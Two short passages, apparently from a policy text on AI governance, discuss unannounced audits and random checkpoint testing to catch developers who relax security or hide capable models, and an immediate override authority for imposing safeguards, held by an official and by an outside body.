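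Unannounced checks work well for behaviour that changes from day to day. If a developer relaxes its security on 10% of days, four random checks a year have a 34% chance of catching it, and 12 have a 72% chance. Four checks on dates known in advance may never catch it. A capability test that takes weeks and needs the developer's staff is harder to run unannounced. A tester can get much the same benefit by requiring the developer to save a checkpoint every week and later choosing at random which ones to test. The developer could still leave its strongest version out of the archive.

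An immediate override limits what anyone can gain from the delay that remains. It can be automatic, like the fast part of the two-speed rule, or a named official can have the authority to impose safeguards without waiting for the filter. An official whose pay depends on the next release may hesitate to use that authority, so an outside body should have it too. Neither should be able to use it to lift safeguards early.
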